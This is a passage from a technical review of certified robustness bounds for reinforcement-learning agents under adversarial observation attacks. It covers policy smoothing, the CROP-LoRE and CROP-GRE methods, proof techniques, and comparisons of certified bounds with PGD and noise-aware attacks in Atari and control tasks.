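The worst-case collection is still complicated, because each dᵢ may depend on everything that happened before it. Kumar and colleagues simplify the attacker in stages and show at each stage that their final guarantee still covers the original attacker.

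The first step is to remove any randomness from the attacker's choices. If an attacker picks among several changes at random, at least one of them does as much harm as the average. An attacker that picks the most harmful change after each possible history is therefore at least as strong as the random one.

The next step in the argument is to let the attacker use its whole budget. At the last step, everything earlier is fixed, so the worst-case set has a flat boundary in the space of the last offset. If the attacker pushes further in the same direction, the distribution of that offset moves further across the boundary, which can only make the outcome less likely.

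The decisive stage moves the budget backwards through the episode. It relies on the symmetry of Gaussian noise, for which only the length of a push matters, not its direction. It first rotates the last push, at step j + 1, so that the push affects only one pixel. The direction of that push may have depended on the noise at step j, but its size does not, because the attacker spends whatever budget is left and had to choose its push at step j before that noise appeared. Both sizes are therefore known at step j, and a single push of length √(|dⱼ|² + |dⱼ₊₁|²) at that step can replace the two. The worst-case collection changes too, but its probability stays the same with and without the attack. Repeating this leaves an attacker that puts all of B into the first pixel of the first frame.

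In the two-step game, the adaptive attacker pushes the second number up or down depending on the agent's first move, which makes the moves less likely to differ. After the rearrangement, the attacker always pushes the first number up by 1, which makes the first noisy number less likely to be negative. The probability that it is negative is 0.5 without the attack and 0.16 with it, as before.

This leaves a comparison of two bell curves, centred at 0 and at B. The worst-case outcome is that the offset of the first pixel stays below some threshold, which must be σΦ⁻¹(p) for the outcome to have probability p without an attacker. The push by B lowers this probability to

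Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An outcome that has probability at least p without an attack therefore has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any attack within the budget, even an adaptive one. Such an attack can raise the probability of an outcome from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). These bounds are the same as for an attacker that chooses its whole attack in advance. Reacting to the noise can help the attacker in a particular game, as in the two-step example, but it doesn't make the worst case over all games any worse.

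In Pong, changing one pixel of the first frame would have almost no effect. The single push only serves to compute a limit that holds for every game. This limit depends only on p, B and σ, and no formula that uses only these quantities can improve on it. The theorem therefore covers random games, agents with memory and continuous actions, for which Zhang and colleagues had left the certification of returns open.

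Take an agent that wins 95% of its games without an attacker. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the guaranteed share of wins is Φ(0.645) = 0.74 when the budget equals σ. It falls to 0.36 at a budget of 2σ and 0.09 at 3σ. The number of test episodes also limits the guarantee. Even if the agent won all 10,000 test episodes, the 95% confidence lower bound on p would be 0.9997, and the guaranteed share of wins would fall below one half at a budget of about 3.4σ.

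### A second proof from differential privacy

The same limit follows from work on differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without revealing whether a particular person's data was used. Publishers often add Gaussian noise to each answer. An analyst who asks many questions can choose each one after seeing the earlier noisy answers, much as an attacker chooses each change after watching the agent. Smith and Thakurta (2022) prove in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* that this freedom does not help the analyst, as long as the squares of the privacy budgets add up to no more than a fixed total. For an attacked agent, each privacy budget corresponds to |dᵢ|/σ, and the total to (B/σ)².

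The proof starts with a single number W drawn from a bell curve of width 1, centred at 0 if there is no attack and at B/σ if there is one. A procedure can turn W into a complete sequence of noisy offsets without information about which centre applies. When the attacker chooses a change dᵢ that uses a share mᵢ = |dᵢ|/B of the budget, the procedure multiplies W by mᵢ, which gives the right average shift. These products are correlated because they all contain W, so the procedure adds noise that exactly cancels the correlation. It can calculate this noise step by step without using the attacker's later choices.

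An entire episode therefore contains no more information about whether there was an attack than W does. If some outcome separated attacked episodes from clean ones more sharply than the formula allows, it could also separate the two bell curves more sharply than is possible. According to Smith and Thakurta, another group independently proved the same theorem in a different way, so the adaptive result for agents does not depend on the details of one long appendix.

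### From a probability to a mean return

In one-point Pong, the mean return is the share of games won, so the theorem bounds it directly. In other games, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem at every possible score. If returns are whole numbers and never negative, the mean return is

P(return ≥ 1) + P(return ≥ 2) + P(return ≥ 3) + …

Each term is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Lowering each probability as far as the theorem allows and adding the results gives a certified lower bound on the mean. The following example uses an invented game with a maximum score of 3.

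| Outcome | No attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return at least 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Return at least 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Return at least 3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Mean return (sum) | 2.74 | 2.47 | 2.09 | 1.11 |

For returns that are not whole numbers, the sum becomes an integral. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training agents to have better certificates, writes the integral as a sum over the sorted returns of the test episodes, with each gap between neighbouring returns multiplied by its guaranteed probability. This version requires non-negative returns. If the lowest possible score is −21, one can add 21 to every return and subtract 21 from the final bound.

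The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of test episodes, and the error bounds on all of the estimates must hold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides a single margin for all thresholds, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) for m episodes and error probability α. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.0136, so the inequality cannot establish a probability above 0.986, even for something that happened in every episode.

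In Cartpole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up, Kumar and colleagues instead estimated each of the 200 thresholds separately and divided the 5% error probability among them. They found that this gave slightly better certificates. The advantage should be largest for agents that almost never fail. If the pole stayed up in all 10,000 episodes, separate estimates would guarantee an 87% chance of success at B = 2σ, while the single margin would guarantee only 58%.

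### The two bounds of CROP-GRE

Wu and colleagues also certify noise-sampled policies by treating the episode as one long input. Their algorithm, CROP-GRE, uses a per-step budget ε instead of an episode budget. Over H steps, this permits a combined change of up to ε√H, because each step's change affects a different part of the long input and the squares of their sizes add. Their Atari experiments use a horizon of 500 steps, so the combined change can be up to about 22 times ε.

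The expectation bound of CROP-GRE rests on a limit to how fast the mean return can change. If the return always lies between J_min and J_max, averaging over Gaussian noise ensures that a combined change of length d lowers the mean by at most [(J_max − J_min)/σ]·√(2/π)·d. The certified bound is therefore

mean return without attack − [(J_max − J_min)/σ] · √(2/π) · ε√H.

CROP-GRE also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which is about 1.2% of the range of possible returns with 10,000 episodes. Wu and colleagues consider the bound too loose for practical use. They attribute this partly to the range, which they take from the rules of the game rather than from the agent's actual returns.

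The constant √(2/π), about 0.80, is also twice as large as necessary. The proof allows the return to be as large as the full range on both sides of the point where the slope is steepest. Measuring the return from the middle of its range doesn't change the slope, but it halves the constant to about 0.40, the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. No smaller constant works for every game.

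A straight line still overstates the loss, because the steepest possible slope cannot continue over a long distance. Wang and colleagues derive a formula that follows the Gaussian curve and needs only the mean and range of the return. They rescale the mean return to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it like the probability p. For the invented three-point game, the bounds on the mean return are as follows, with B = ε√H and no allowance for sampling error.

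| Bound on the mean return | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over score thresholds | 2.47 | 2.09 | 1.11 |
| Gaussian curve, mean and range only | 2.42 | 1.92 | 0.78 |
| Straight line, constant halved | 2.14 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| Straight line, as in CROP-GRE | 1.54 | 0.35 | vacuous |

All four rows describe the same agent, so the differences between them come only from how loose each certificate is. Li and colleagues build on another family of bounds, which use a divergence to measure how much attacked episodes differ from clean ones.

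The percentile bound of CROP-GRE avoids most of this loss. To certify the p-th percentile of the attacked returns, it reads off a lower percentile of the returns without an attacker:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

Suppose the target is the median, so p = 0.5, and the attacker may change each of 500 observations by a tenth of σ. The combined change is then 2.24σ and p′ is 0.013. If the agent plays 10,000 noisy episodes, about 127 returns fall below this percentile. After a correction for sampling error, the certified bound is roughly the 108th-lowest return. At least half of all attacked episodes should then have this return or a higher one.

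For larger budgets, p′ becomes so small that even the lowest of the 10,000 returns may not be low enough to serve as a bound. With 500 steps, this happens for the median once ε exceeds about 0.15σ, and CROP-GRE then gives no percentile bound. Wu and colleagues describe this limit as usually large enough. They also note that the certified value is always a return the agent obtained, such as a whole number of points, and does not depend on J_min or J_max.

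The percentile bound and the sum over score thresholds use the same inequality. The sum uses it to bound the probability that the agent reaches each score, while the percentile bound uses it to bound the score at a given probability p. Averaging the percentile bounds over every p from 0 to 1 gives the same bound on the mean as the sum, so Wu and colleagues could have computed a much better bound on the mean from the episodes they had already played.

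### Does CROP-GRE hold against an adaptive attacker?

The paper that introduced this method states that the guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses changes in response to earlier noise. The proof treats the return as a function of one fixed list of changes and then averages over the noise, but with such an attacker there is no fixed list.

This excludes ordinary attacks as well as unusually clever ones. Wu and colleagues tested their bounds with projected gradient descent, which computes each change from the current frame. In a game, that frame depends on the agent's earlier moves and therefore on the earlier noise, so strictly speaking, the published proof does not cover the attack used in their experiments.

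The theorem of Kumar and colleagues solves this problem. An attacker that changes each of H observations by at most ε makes a combined change of at most ε√H, whatever it has seen. The theorem therefore covers it as an adaptive attacker with an episode budget of B = ε√H. Both papers use noise-sampled policies, so the theorem applies to the same kind of agent.

For the percentile bound, let y be the certified return. Without an attacker, the agent scores less than y with probability at most p′. An attack can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + ε√H/σ), which equals p by the definition of p′. The p-th percentile of the attacked returns is therefore at least y, as CROP-GRE reports. For the expectation bound, the theorem implies that an attack lowers the probability of reaching any given score by less than 0.4B/σ. Adding up these decreases over all scores shows that the mean falls by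 less than 0.4(J_max − J_min)B/σ. CROP-GRE subtracts twice that amount, so its expectation bound also holds.

The bounds that Wu and colleagues published also hold, unchanged, against adaptive attackers with the same per-step budget. A simpler theorem than the one for episode budgets would be enough to show this, because the limit at each step is fixed in advance. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) prove such a theorem in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* for image classifiers that examine a picture in several noisy steps, where each step can depend on the results of earlier ones. With k equally noisy steps, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of √k, the same as if the steps were independent.

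Policy smoothing and the repaired CROP-GRE both still require the attacker to choose each change without knowing the noise for that frame, though it may know all past noise. Suppose an agent wins a one-step game whenever its noisy reading stays within 1.96σ of zero, which happens 95% of the time. Against an attacker with a budget of σ, the theorem guarantees a 74% chance of winning. But an attacker who sees the noise first can push the reading beyond 1.96σ whenever it is already more than 0.96σ from zero, so the agent wins only 66% of the time. A program that draws its noise from a seeded random number generator therefore has no certificate against an attacker who knows the seed.

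## Which budgets, episode lengths and tasks do the certificates cover?

The published bounds differ in norm, budget, noise and episode length, so a high bound from one method may cover much weaker attacks than a low bound from another. The first table lists the attacks that each method covers. All figures for Atari games assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Certificate | Attacker's budget | Smoothing noise σ | Examples of budgets | Confidence |
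|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions certified by bound propagation | ℓ∞, per step | none | 1/255 | no sampling error |
| CROP-LoRE | ℓ2, per step | 0.001 to 4.0 in Atari games | 1.2 and 1.5 in Freeway | 95% per attacked state |
| CROP-GRE | ℓ2, per step | 0.001 to 4.0 in Atari games | up to 0.15σ over 500 steps | 95% |
| Policy smoothing | ℓ2, whole episode | 0.05 and 0.1 in Atari games, 0.2 to 1.0 in Cartpole, 0.4 to 2.0 in Highway | 0.4 in Freeway, 1.0 in Cartpole, 2.0 in Highway | 95% |
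| Bound on the exponential utility | ℓ1 or ℓ2, whole episode | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 99% |

The noise levels and budgets for policy smoothing come from Wang and colleagues, who apply Kumar and colleagues' certificate to better-trained agents. The 95% figure comes from Kumar and colleagues' original paper. The second table lists the tasks.

| Certificate | Tasks and steps per episode | Start state | Random games? | Actions |
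|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions certified by bound propagation | Pong and Freeway, full games | those of the tested episodes | no | discrete |
| CROP-LoRE | Pong and Freeway (200), Cartpole and Highway (10) | one, fixed | no | few, discrete |
| CROP-GRE | Pong and Freeway (500), Cartpole (200), Highway (30) | random | yes | discrete in the experiments |
| Policy smoothing | one-point Pong (about 100), Freeway (250), Cartpole (200), Mountain Car (999), also Highway and Bank Heist | random | yes | discrete or continuous |
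| Bound on the exponential utility | Lunar Lander, Cartpole, machine replacement | given | yes | discrete |

Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, is the only task in the table with continuous actions. It is also very small, since the agent observes only a position and a velocity and chooses one acceleration. Kumar and colleagues removed the fuel penalty, so the return is 1 if the car arrives in time and 0 if not.

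### Converting one budget into another

A certificate for one kind of budget also covers any attack that fits inside that budget. For episodes of H steps and frames of n pixel values, this gives the following conversions.

| A certificate for | also covers |
|---|---|
| an ℓ2 episode budget B | an ℓ2 per-step budget of B/√H |
| an ℓ2 per-step budget ε | an ℓ2 episode budget of ε |
| an ℓ2 change of b to a frame | an ℓ∞ change of b/√n, or an ℓ1 change of b |
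| an ℓ∞ change of e to a frame | an ℓ2 change of e |

A per-step certificate also covers an episode budget of the same size, because no single frame can change by more than all frames combined. CROP-LoRE's bound for Freeway at ε = 1.2 therefore holds for episode budgets up to 1.2, three times the 0.4 in the first table. Conversely, a certificate for an episode budget of 0.4 over 250 steps covers a per-step budget of only 0.025.

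The conversions keep the guarantees valid but make them loose. If an attacker shifts every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255, or one grey level, the change has an ℓ2 size of 0.33 per frame and 3.3 over the 100 steps of one-point Pong. For a smoothed agent that wins 95% of its games, policy smoothing guarantees a win rate above 50% as long as the budget is below 1.645σ. A budget of 3.3 therefore requires a σ of about 2.0, which is twice the whole range from black to white.

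Wang and colleagues use noise with σ of at most 0.1 in Pong, and even without noise their agents won only about 90% of their games. For an agent that wins 95% of its games at σ = 0.1, the guaranteed win rate drops to 50% at an episode budget of 0.16. An attacker who spreads that budget evenly over 100 frames can change about 17 of the 7,056 pixels in each frame by one grey level.

An agent may withstand the one-level shift with far less noise than σ = 2.0. The proof requires that much noise because it must cover every attack within an ℓ2 budget of 3.3, including some that an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 rules out. For example, an attacker could turn ten black pixels white in a single frame, which may be enough to draw a second ball in Pong.

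Budgets for different tasks are not directly comparable either. A Cartpole observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, which Wu and colleagues do not rescale. An episode ends when the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians, so an attacker with an episode budget of 0.2 can make an upright pole appear to lean almost that far, but only once. In an Atari game, the same budget is too small to shift every pixel in one frame by one grey level.

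### Other norms

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the problem for a general ℓp norm, which adds up the p-th powers of all changes and takes the p-th root. To simplify the analysis, it assumes the attacker spends the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. Li and colleagues build on this work and assume that the attacker changes only the first observation.

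For ℓ2, neither assumption weakens the guarantee, because Kumar and colleagues proved that their limit for such an attack also holds for any adaptive attack over the whole episode. The same is true for ℓ1, since a change with an ℓ1 norm of ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. For ℓp norms with p above 2, the attacker does better by spreading the budget. A change with an ℓ4 norm of 1, spread evenly over the 705,600 pixels of a 100-frame episode, has an ℓ2 norm of 29. A proof limited to the first coordinate would not cover this attack. Li and colleagues use only ℓ1 and ℓ2 in their experiments.

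The ℓ1 certificate covers fewer attacks than an ℓ2 certificate with the same budget, yet its guarantee can be weaker. It limits the total variation distance between attacked and clean episodes to 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.38 when the attack budget ε equals the noise level σ. If a policy wins 95% of clean episodes, the certificate then guarantees only a 57% win rate under attack. Policy smoothing guarantees 74% against every ℓ2 attack of that size, including all the ℓ1 attacks.

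The noise level also makes much of their tested range uninformative. With σ = 0.05, a budget of 1 is 20σ. If an agent succeeds in all of 10,000 clean episodes, policy smoothing guarantees success in only about 0.5% of attacked episodes at a budget of 6σ, or 0.3, and no formula based on the same information can guarantee more. So for most budgets between 0 and 1, a valid bound of this kind can barely exceed the lowest possible return.

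### How large can the budget be?

CROP-GRE gives no percentile bound once even the lowest of its 10,000 clean returns is too high. The lowest return is a valid bound with 95% confidence only if at least one return falls below percentile p′ with 95% probability. This requires

(1 − p′)^10,000 ≤ 0.05,

so p′ must be at least 0.0003, which lies 3.4 standard deviations below the centre of a bell curve. For the median, the combined change ε√H can therefore be at most 3.4σ, which gives

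ε ≤ 3.4σ/√H.

The limit for the median attacked return is 0.24σ for 200 steps and 0.15σ for 500. For the 10th percentile, which matters more if failures do serious harm, the limit drops to 0.10σ at 500 steps. Playing a hundred times as many episodes would raise the limit for the median by only about a third.

The expectation bound stops being useful at a smaller ε. It subtracts 0.80(J_max − J_min)ε√H/σ from the clean mean, so once ε reaches 1.25σ/√H, it guarantees no more than the lowest possible return, even for an agent that always gets the highest return without an attack. At 500 steps this limit is 0.056σ, or 0.028σ for an agent whose clean mean is halfway between the lowest and highest return. The proof allows the constant to be halved, which would double both limits.

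CROP-LoRE also has a ceiling, but it does not depend on the number of steps. With 10,000 noisy copies, the margin for sampling error is 1.2% of the range of Q-values. After this correction, the rescaled value of the best action is at most 0.988 and that of any other action is at least 0.012, so no certified radius can exceed 2.25σ. At larger budgets, the search must treat every action as possible at every step, so the bound is the lowest return from any sequence of actions.

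In Freeway, the RADIAL-RL agent comes fairly close to this ceiling. At σ = 0.75, it has a certified return of 2 for ε = 1.2, or 1.6σ. Over the 200 steps of the search, that budget allows a combined change of 17, or 23σ. CROP-GRE's median bound would only cover changes up to 3.4σ, a little over a seventh of that.

The difference arises because every action of a noise-averaged policy can have a radius comparable to σ, while under a noise-sampled policy the attacker's changes add up over the episode until they can be distinguished from the noise. Noise-averaging is far slower, however, and does not help every agent. In Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of at most 0.03, which limits the per-step budget to 0.067 even if the Q-values are as far apart as possible.

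### Which image did the network receive?

A per-step ℓ2 budget of 1.2 can mean quite different things depending on the size of the image. Wu and colleagues describe the Atari observations as colour images of 210 × 160 pixels. They do not state whether their networks receive images of that size or smaller ones. The budget covers an equal shift of every pixel by the following amounts:

| Network input | Numbers in the input | Shift covered by ε = 1.2 |
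|---|---|---|
| one 84 × 84 grey frame | 7,056 | 3.6 grey levels |
| four 84 × 84 grey frames | 28,224 | 1.8 grey levels |
| one 210 × 160 colour frame | 100,800 | 0.96 grey levels |

The Freeway certificate covers an attack of 1/255 per pixel, a common budget in work on Atari agents, with either of the smaller inputs, but its limit is slightly below 1/255 with the full colour frame.

Wu and colleagues probably used the smaller input size. Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use 84 × 84 grey frames, and Kumar and colleagues call the software that produces them standard. Wu and colleagues also took several of their networks, including the RADIAL-RL agent, already trained from other groups, so the input size of those networks was already fixed. Those groups' code would show which size it was.

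### What else limits CROP-LoRE?

CROP-LoRE covers the largest per-step ℓ2 budgets of these methods, but only in deterministic games. In a game with randomness, its search would need a separate branch for every chance event.

CROP-LoRE requires deterministic games, which excludes the version of Atari that Kumar and colleagues use, where some of the agent's actions are randomly made "sticky". They chose that version because in a fully deterministic game, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, so no change to its observations could affect its return. CROP-LoRE's bounds are still informative about agents that use their observations, but the games it covers are an easy case for a defender because perfect robustness from a given start is possible without observations.

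The bound also holds for only one start state. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all starts have some minimum certified return, one would need 59 randomly chosen starts that all reach it. Each search takes between a few hours and five days, so 59 searches could take most of a year on one machine.

The number of possible actions also matters. Freeway has 3, Pong has 6 and Bank Heist has 18. If every action is possible at every step, a 10-step search has about a thousand action sequences in Cartpole and almost ten million in Highway, which has 5 actions. Wu and colleagues write that the method does not suit large action sets or long horizons.

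They stop after 10 steps in Cartpole and Highway because these tasks give rewards so often. Ten steps is a third of an episode in Highway and a twentieth in Cartpole. The first 10 steps are especially uninformative in Cartpole, where even an agent that always pushes the cart the same way keeps the pole up for about nine steps, so a bound over 10 steps can hardly be low. The 200-step bounds for CROP-GRE and policy smoothing are a much harder test of the same agents.

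### How confident are CROP-LoRE's bounds?

Every certified radius has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample of noisy copies. A single wrong radius can make the search overlook an action that an attacker could force, and therefore a trajectory with a lower return. If the error probability at each state is α and errors are independent, the probability that the whole bound holds is at least

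(1 − α)^N,

where N is the number of states at which an attack is possible. With α = 0.05, this guaranteed confidence is 60% for 10 such states and falls below one half at 14.

Wu and colleagues reply that N is typically small because attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but their certificate does not assume such an attacker. Their threat model explicitly allows changes to every observation, and their search allows the full ε at every step. N is then at least 200 for a 200-step episode, even before counting states off the clean trajectory, and the guaranteed confidence is about 0.004%. If an attacker could disturb only a few steps, the search should use that limit, which would also make the tree smaller and the bound higher.

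The formula also slightly overstates the guaranteed confidence, because α is the error probability for each action's estimated value, and a radius depends on at least two of these estimates. But Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so real errors are probably much rarer than one in twenty, and a low guaranteed confidence doesn't mean that the published bounds are wrong.

More samples would solve the problem. To guarantee 95% confidence across all 200 states, α has to be about 0.00026 per state. The sampling margin grows only with the square root of ln(1/α), so about 28,000 noisy copies would give the same margin as the present 10,000. Even for a tree of a million states, 56,000 would be enough. Smoothing would take about three to six times as long, a small increase compared with the exponential growth of the tree.

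Policy smoothing avoids this problem because it treats each complete episode as one sample. Its 95% confidence applies to the final bound, regardless of how many steps an episode has. With the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin, the bounds computed from one set of episodes hold for all budgets simultaneously with 95% confidence.

### Comparison with the budgets that attackers use

The 2017 study of FGSM attacks on Atari agents found large losses at a change of 0.001 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents to withstand a change of 1/255, as did the RADIAL-RL team. The next table compares these two attack sizes with the largest changes the smoothing certificates cover, assuming the input is one 84 × 84 frame. "At most" marks a theoretical ceiling that the agents may not reach.

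| Attack or certificate | ℓ2 change per step | Equal shift of every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, one-point Pong, σ = 0.1, win rate from 95% to 50% | 0.016 | 0.05 grey levels |
| CROP-LoRE, Pong, σ = 0.03 | at most 0.067 | at most 0.20 grey levels |
| **Attack with 0.001 per pixel** | 0.084 | 0.26 grey levels |
| CROP-GRE, median, Freeway, σ = 1.0, 500 steps | at most 0.15 | at most 0.47 grey levels |
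| **Attack with 1/255 per pixel** | 0.33 | 1 grey level |
| CROP-LoRE, Freeway, σ = 0.75, 200 steps | 1.2 | 3.6 grey levels |

In Pong, none of the smoothing certificates covers even the weaker attack at these noise levels. Only the return certificate for Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent covers it, and that certificate holds in the tested episodes for any change up to 1/255. In Freeway, both this approach and CROP-LoRE cover the stronger attack, though CROP-LoRE covers only 200 steps.

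For Bank Heist and RoadRunner, no return certificate described here reaches 1/255, because bound propagation leaves some actions uncertified. Wang and colleagues certify returns in Bank Heist, but the benefit of their training is most visible for episode budgets up to 0.3, which is too small to shift even one frame by one grey level. The largest budget in their attack experiments on Atari games, 0.35, is just enough for one such shift per episode.

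MuJoCo, a physics simulator, provides the usual benchmark tasks for agents with continuous actions, such as making a simulated robot walk. None of the experiments in the tables above includes a MuJoCo task, so the tested certificates do not cover attacks on these robots at any budget. CROP-LoRE cannot search a continuous range of actions.

Policy smoothing applies in theory, but long episodes are a serious obstacle. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 numbers in each observation and up to 1,000 steps per episode. Suppose each number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can change it by 0.1 at every step. Over a full episode, the combined ℓ2 change is 0.1 × √11,000, or about 10.5. To guarantee that an outcome with a 95% probability without an attack stays above 50% under attack, the smoothing noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 6.4, more than six times the normal variation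 in the robot's observations.

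## How large is the measured gap, and how strong were the attacks?

Wu et al. and Kumar et al. both attacked the agents they had certified, with very different results. The certified bound often equals the attacked return for noise-averaged policies, but noise-sampled policies do much better under attack than their bounds guarantee. Both groups used fairly simple attacks, and later experiments show that a simple attack can miss most of the harm an attacker could do.

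### Where the bound equals the attacked return

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods, six of them on Pong and Freeway and all nine on Cartpole and Highway. They attacked these agents with PGD, using 10 gradient steps per observation and keeping every change within the per-step budget ε. They ran the attack only once for each CROP-LoRE setting. They describe the attacks as a demonstration, because the certificates hold regardless of the attack.

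The CROP paper plots the attacked returns as curves next to the bounds. In the Atari games, the CROP-LoRE bound and the attacked return coincide over a wide range of ε. In Cartpole, they coincide as long as ε is not too large. Where they coincide, the bound is tight and no attack could lower the return further, and a single run is enough to establish this. If a gap remains, a single run is much weaker evidence that the bound is loose, since another attack might have closed the gap.

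The gap tests the proof and the attack only at intermediate values of ε, because a zero gap is easy to reach at both ends of the range. If ε is smaller than every certified radius on the clean trajectory, no attack can change any action, so even an attack that does nothing produces a zero gap. When ε is very large, the bound falls to 0, and any attack that stops the agent from scoring matches it.

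Short episodes and whole-number scores also hide small losses in performance. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. A full game lasts about 2,000 steps and the best agents score 34, so a crossing takes about 60 steps. CROP-LoRE's 200-step episodes therefore leave time for only three crossings, and the bounds that Wu and colleagues quote are 3, 2, 1 or 0. Three crossings take about 180 steps, so an attacker could delay the chicken by 20 steps without changing the score. Over a full game, delays at the same rate would lower the score by about three points.

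Cartpole leaves even less room for a gap. A bad agent still keeps the pole up for most of the 10 steps, so the bound and the attacked return can hardly differ by more than a point or two.

In Highway, the RADIAL-RL and CARRL agents show a gap at high noise levels that Wu and colleagues call non-negligible. Rewards depend on the car's speed and lane, so returns can differ by fractions of a point, and the attacked return equals the bound only if the attack finds a trajectory exactly as bad as the worst one in the search. A run of PGD follows only one of the almost ten million possible action sequences, so an attack that picks each change without planning ahead could easily miss the worst one.

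The length of these Highway episodes is also unclear. Wu and colleagues give the search horizon as 10 steps in their paper, but as 30 steps, a full episode, on their results website. A gap over 30 steps would be less surprising, because the attacker would have to get three times as many decisions right.

Some gaps in the other tasks are above zero too. Wu and colleagues report that agents with the same return under attack can have very different certified bounds, so at least one agent in any such pair must have a large gap. Where the CROP-LoRE bound for Pong is zero, the gap equals the agent's return under attack.

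CROP-GRE's bounds for noise-sampled policies are looser. Wu and colleagues found that, on all four tasks, the median bound was much closer to the attacked return than the expectation bound was. At least half of what the expectation bound subtracts from the clean mean is certificate slack, because the constant in its proof is too large. For example, with ε = 0.01σ over 500 steps, the bound subtracts 18% of the range of possible returns, although no attack can lower the mean by more than 9% of that range.

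### An attack that saves its budget

Kumar and colleagues needed a different attack, because an attacker with an episode budget also has to decide when to spend it. Against an undefended DQN agent, their attacker does the following at each new frame:

1. It computes the Q-values for the true frame and selects as targets all actions whose value is at least λ below that of the best action.
2. For each target, it changes the frame by PGD until the network prefers that action or the remaining budget is too small.
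3. It uses the change that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value and deducts the size of this change from the budget. If no change succeeds, it leaves the frame alone.

The budget limits the sum of squares, so an attacker who starts with 0.5 and spends 0.3 has 0.4 left. The threshold λ keeps the attacker from wasting budget on unimportant frames. In one-point Pong, where a Q-value is roughly the probability of winning, Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and reported the lowest mean return at each budget. The attack takes more gradient steps at larger budgets, from 40 at 0.2 to 200 at 1.0. For Mountain Car, which has continuous actions, the attacker instead minimises the estimated value of the agent's action plus a penalty on the squared size of the change.

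Each attacked return is a mean over 1,000 episodes, or 250 for Mountain Car. An attacked episode took 20 to 44 seconds in Mountain Car, compared with about one second in Pong. At a win rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 episodes and 1.9 with 250, so sampling error explains little of a large gap.

The attack worked well on undefended agents, and in one-point Pong and Cartpole it pushed their returns below the smoothed agents' certified bounds. How impressive this is depends on how fragile the undefended agent was. The Cartpole agent in the main experiment takes the last five observations (20 numbers) as input. Kumar and colleagues also trained an agent that uses only the current observation, which describes the whole state of the game, and it was much harder to attack. With this input, the smoothed agent's certified bound exceeded the undefended agent's return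 under attack only at large attack budgets.

To attack the smoothed agents, Kumar and colleagues replaced each Q-value with its average over 128 noisy copies of the frame. Their attacker also knew the noise in earlier frames, as the threat model allows. The agents still did far better than their certified bounds. The attacker kept all pixel values between black and white, although the certificate also covers changes beyond those limits. This restriction probably matters little compared with the choice of what to optimise.

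### Why noise-sampled policies are hard to attack

Average Q-values are a poor target for an attack when the agent acts on a single noisy copy. Suppose that after an attack, the good action's Q-value is higher by 1 in 60% of noise draws, and the bad action's is higher by 2 in the other 40%. The bad action's average Q-value is then higher by 0.2, so the attack counts as a success even though the agent still takes the good action 60% of the time.

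The rule for saving budget makes this worse, because the attacker stops changing the frame as soon as the average favours the bad action. Any further change would be wasted against an undefended agent, but a noise-sampled agent may still take the good action about half the time at that point, and in Pong it can often correct a bad move a few frames later. To harm it reliably, the attacker would have to keep changing the frame until the average favoured the bad action by a wide margin.

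A better attack would estimate how often the agent takes each action after a given change, then choose the change that minimises the expected value of the agent's action. It would also count partial success, since slightly raising the chance of a bad move at many frames might be worthwhile even if that move never becomes the most likely one.

At small budgets, however, even a perfect attacker has little influence over individual actions. The noise limits how far a change can shift the action probabilities, so an attacker that spends a budget of σ on one frame has at most a 38% chance of changing that action. If it spreads the budget evenly over 100 frames, the limit is 4% per frame, or about four changed actions in the whole episode. These figures assume an agent that uses one frame at a time, since an agent that takes several frames as input receives each change more than once.

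A Pong agent can probably survive four wrong moves unless they come at bad moments. The true worst-case return may therefore be well above the certified bound, even though the attack was also far from optimal.

### Attacks that take the noise into account

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that attacks on smoothed agents had been too weak. Its agents, called S-DQN, make many noisy copies of each frame and use a second network to remove the noise before passing them to the Q-network. Each copy yields a vote for an action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. It behaves much like a noise-averaged policy, except that it averages votes instead of Q-values.

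Ordinary PGD computes its gradients on a frame without noise, although the agent never acts on such a frame. Sun and colleagues changed the attack to add fresh noise before every gradient step. The attacker then tries to lower the probability of the action that would have won the vote. They modified PA-AD, a learned attacker described below, in the same way. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

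| Game | No attack | PGD | PGD with noise | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

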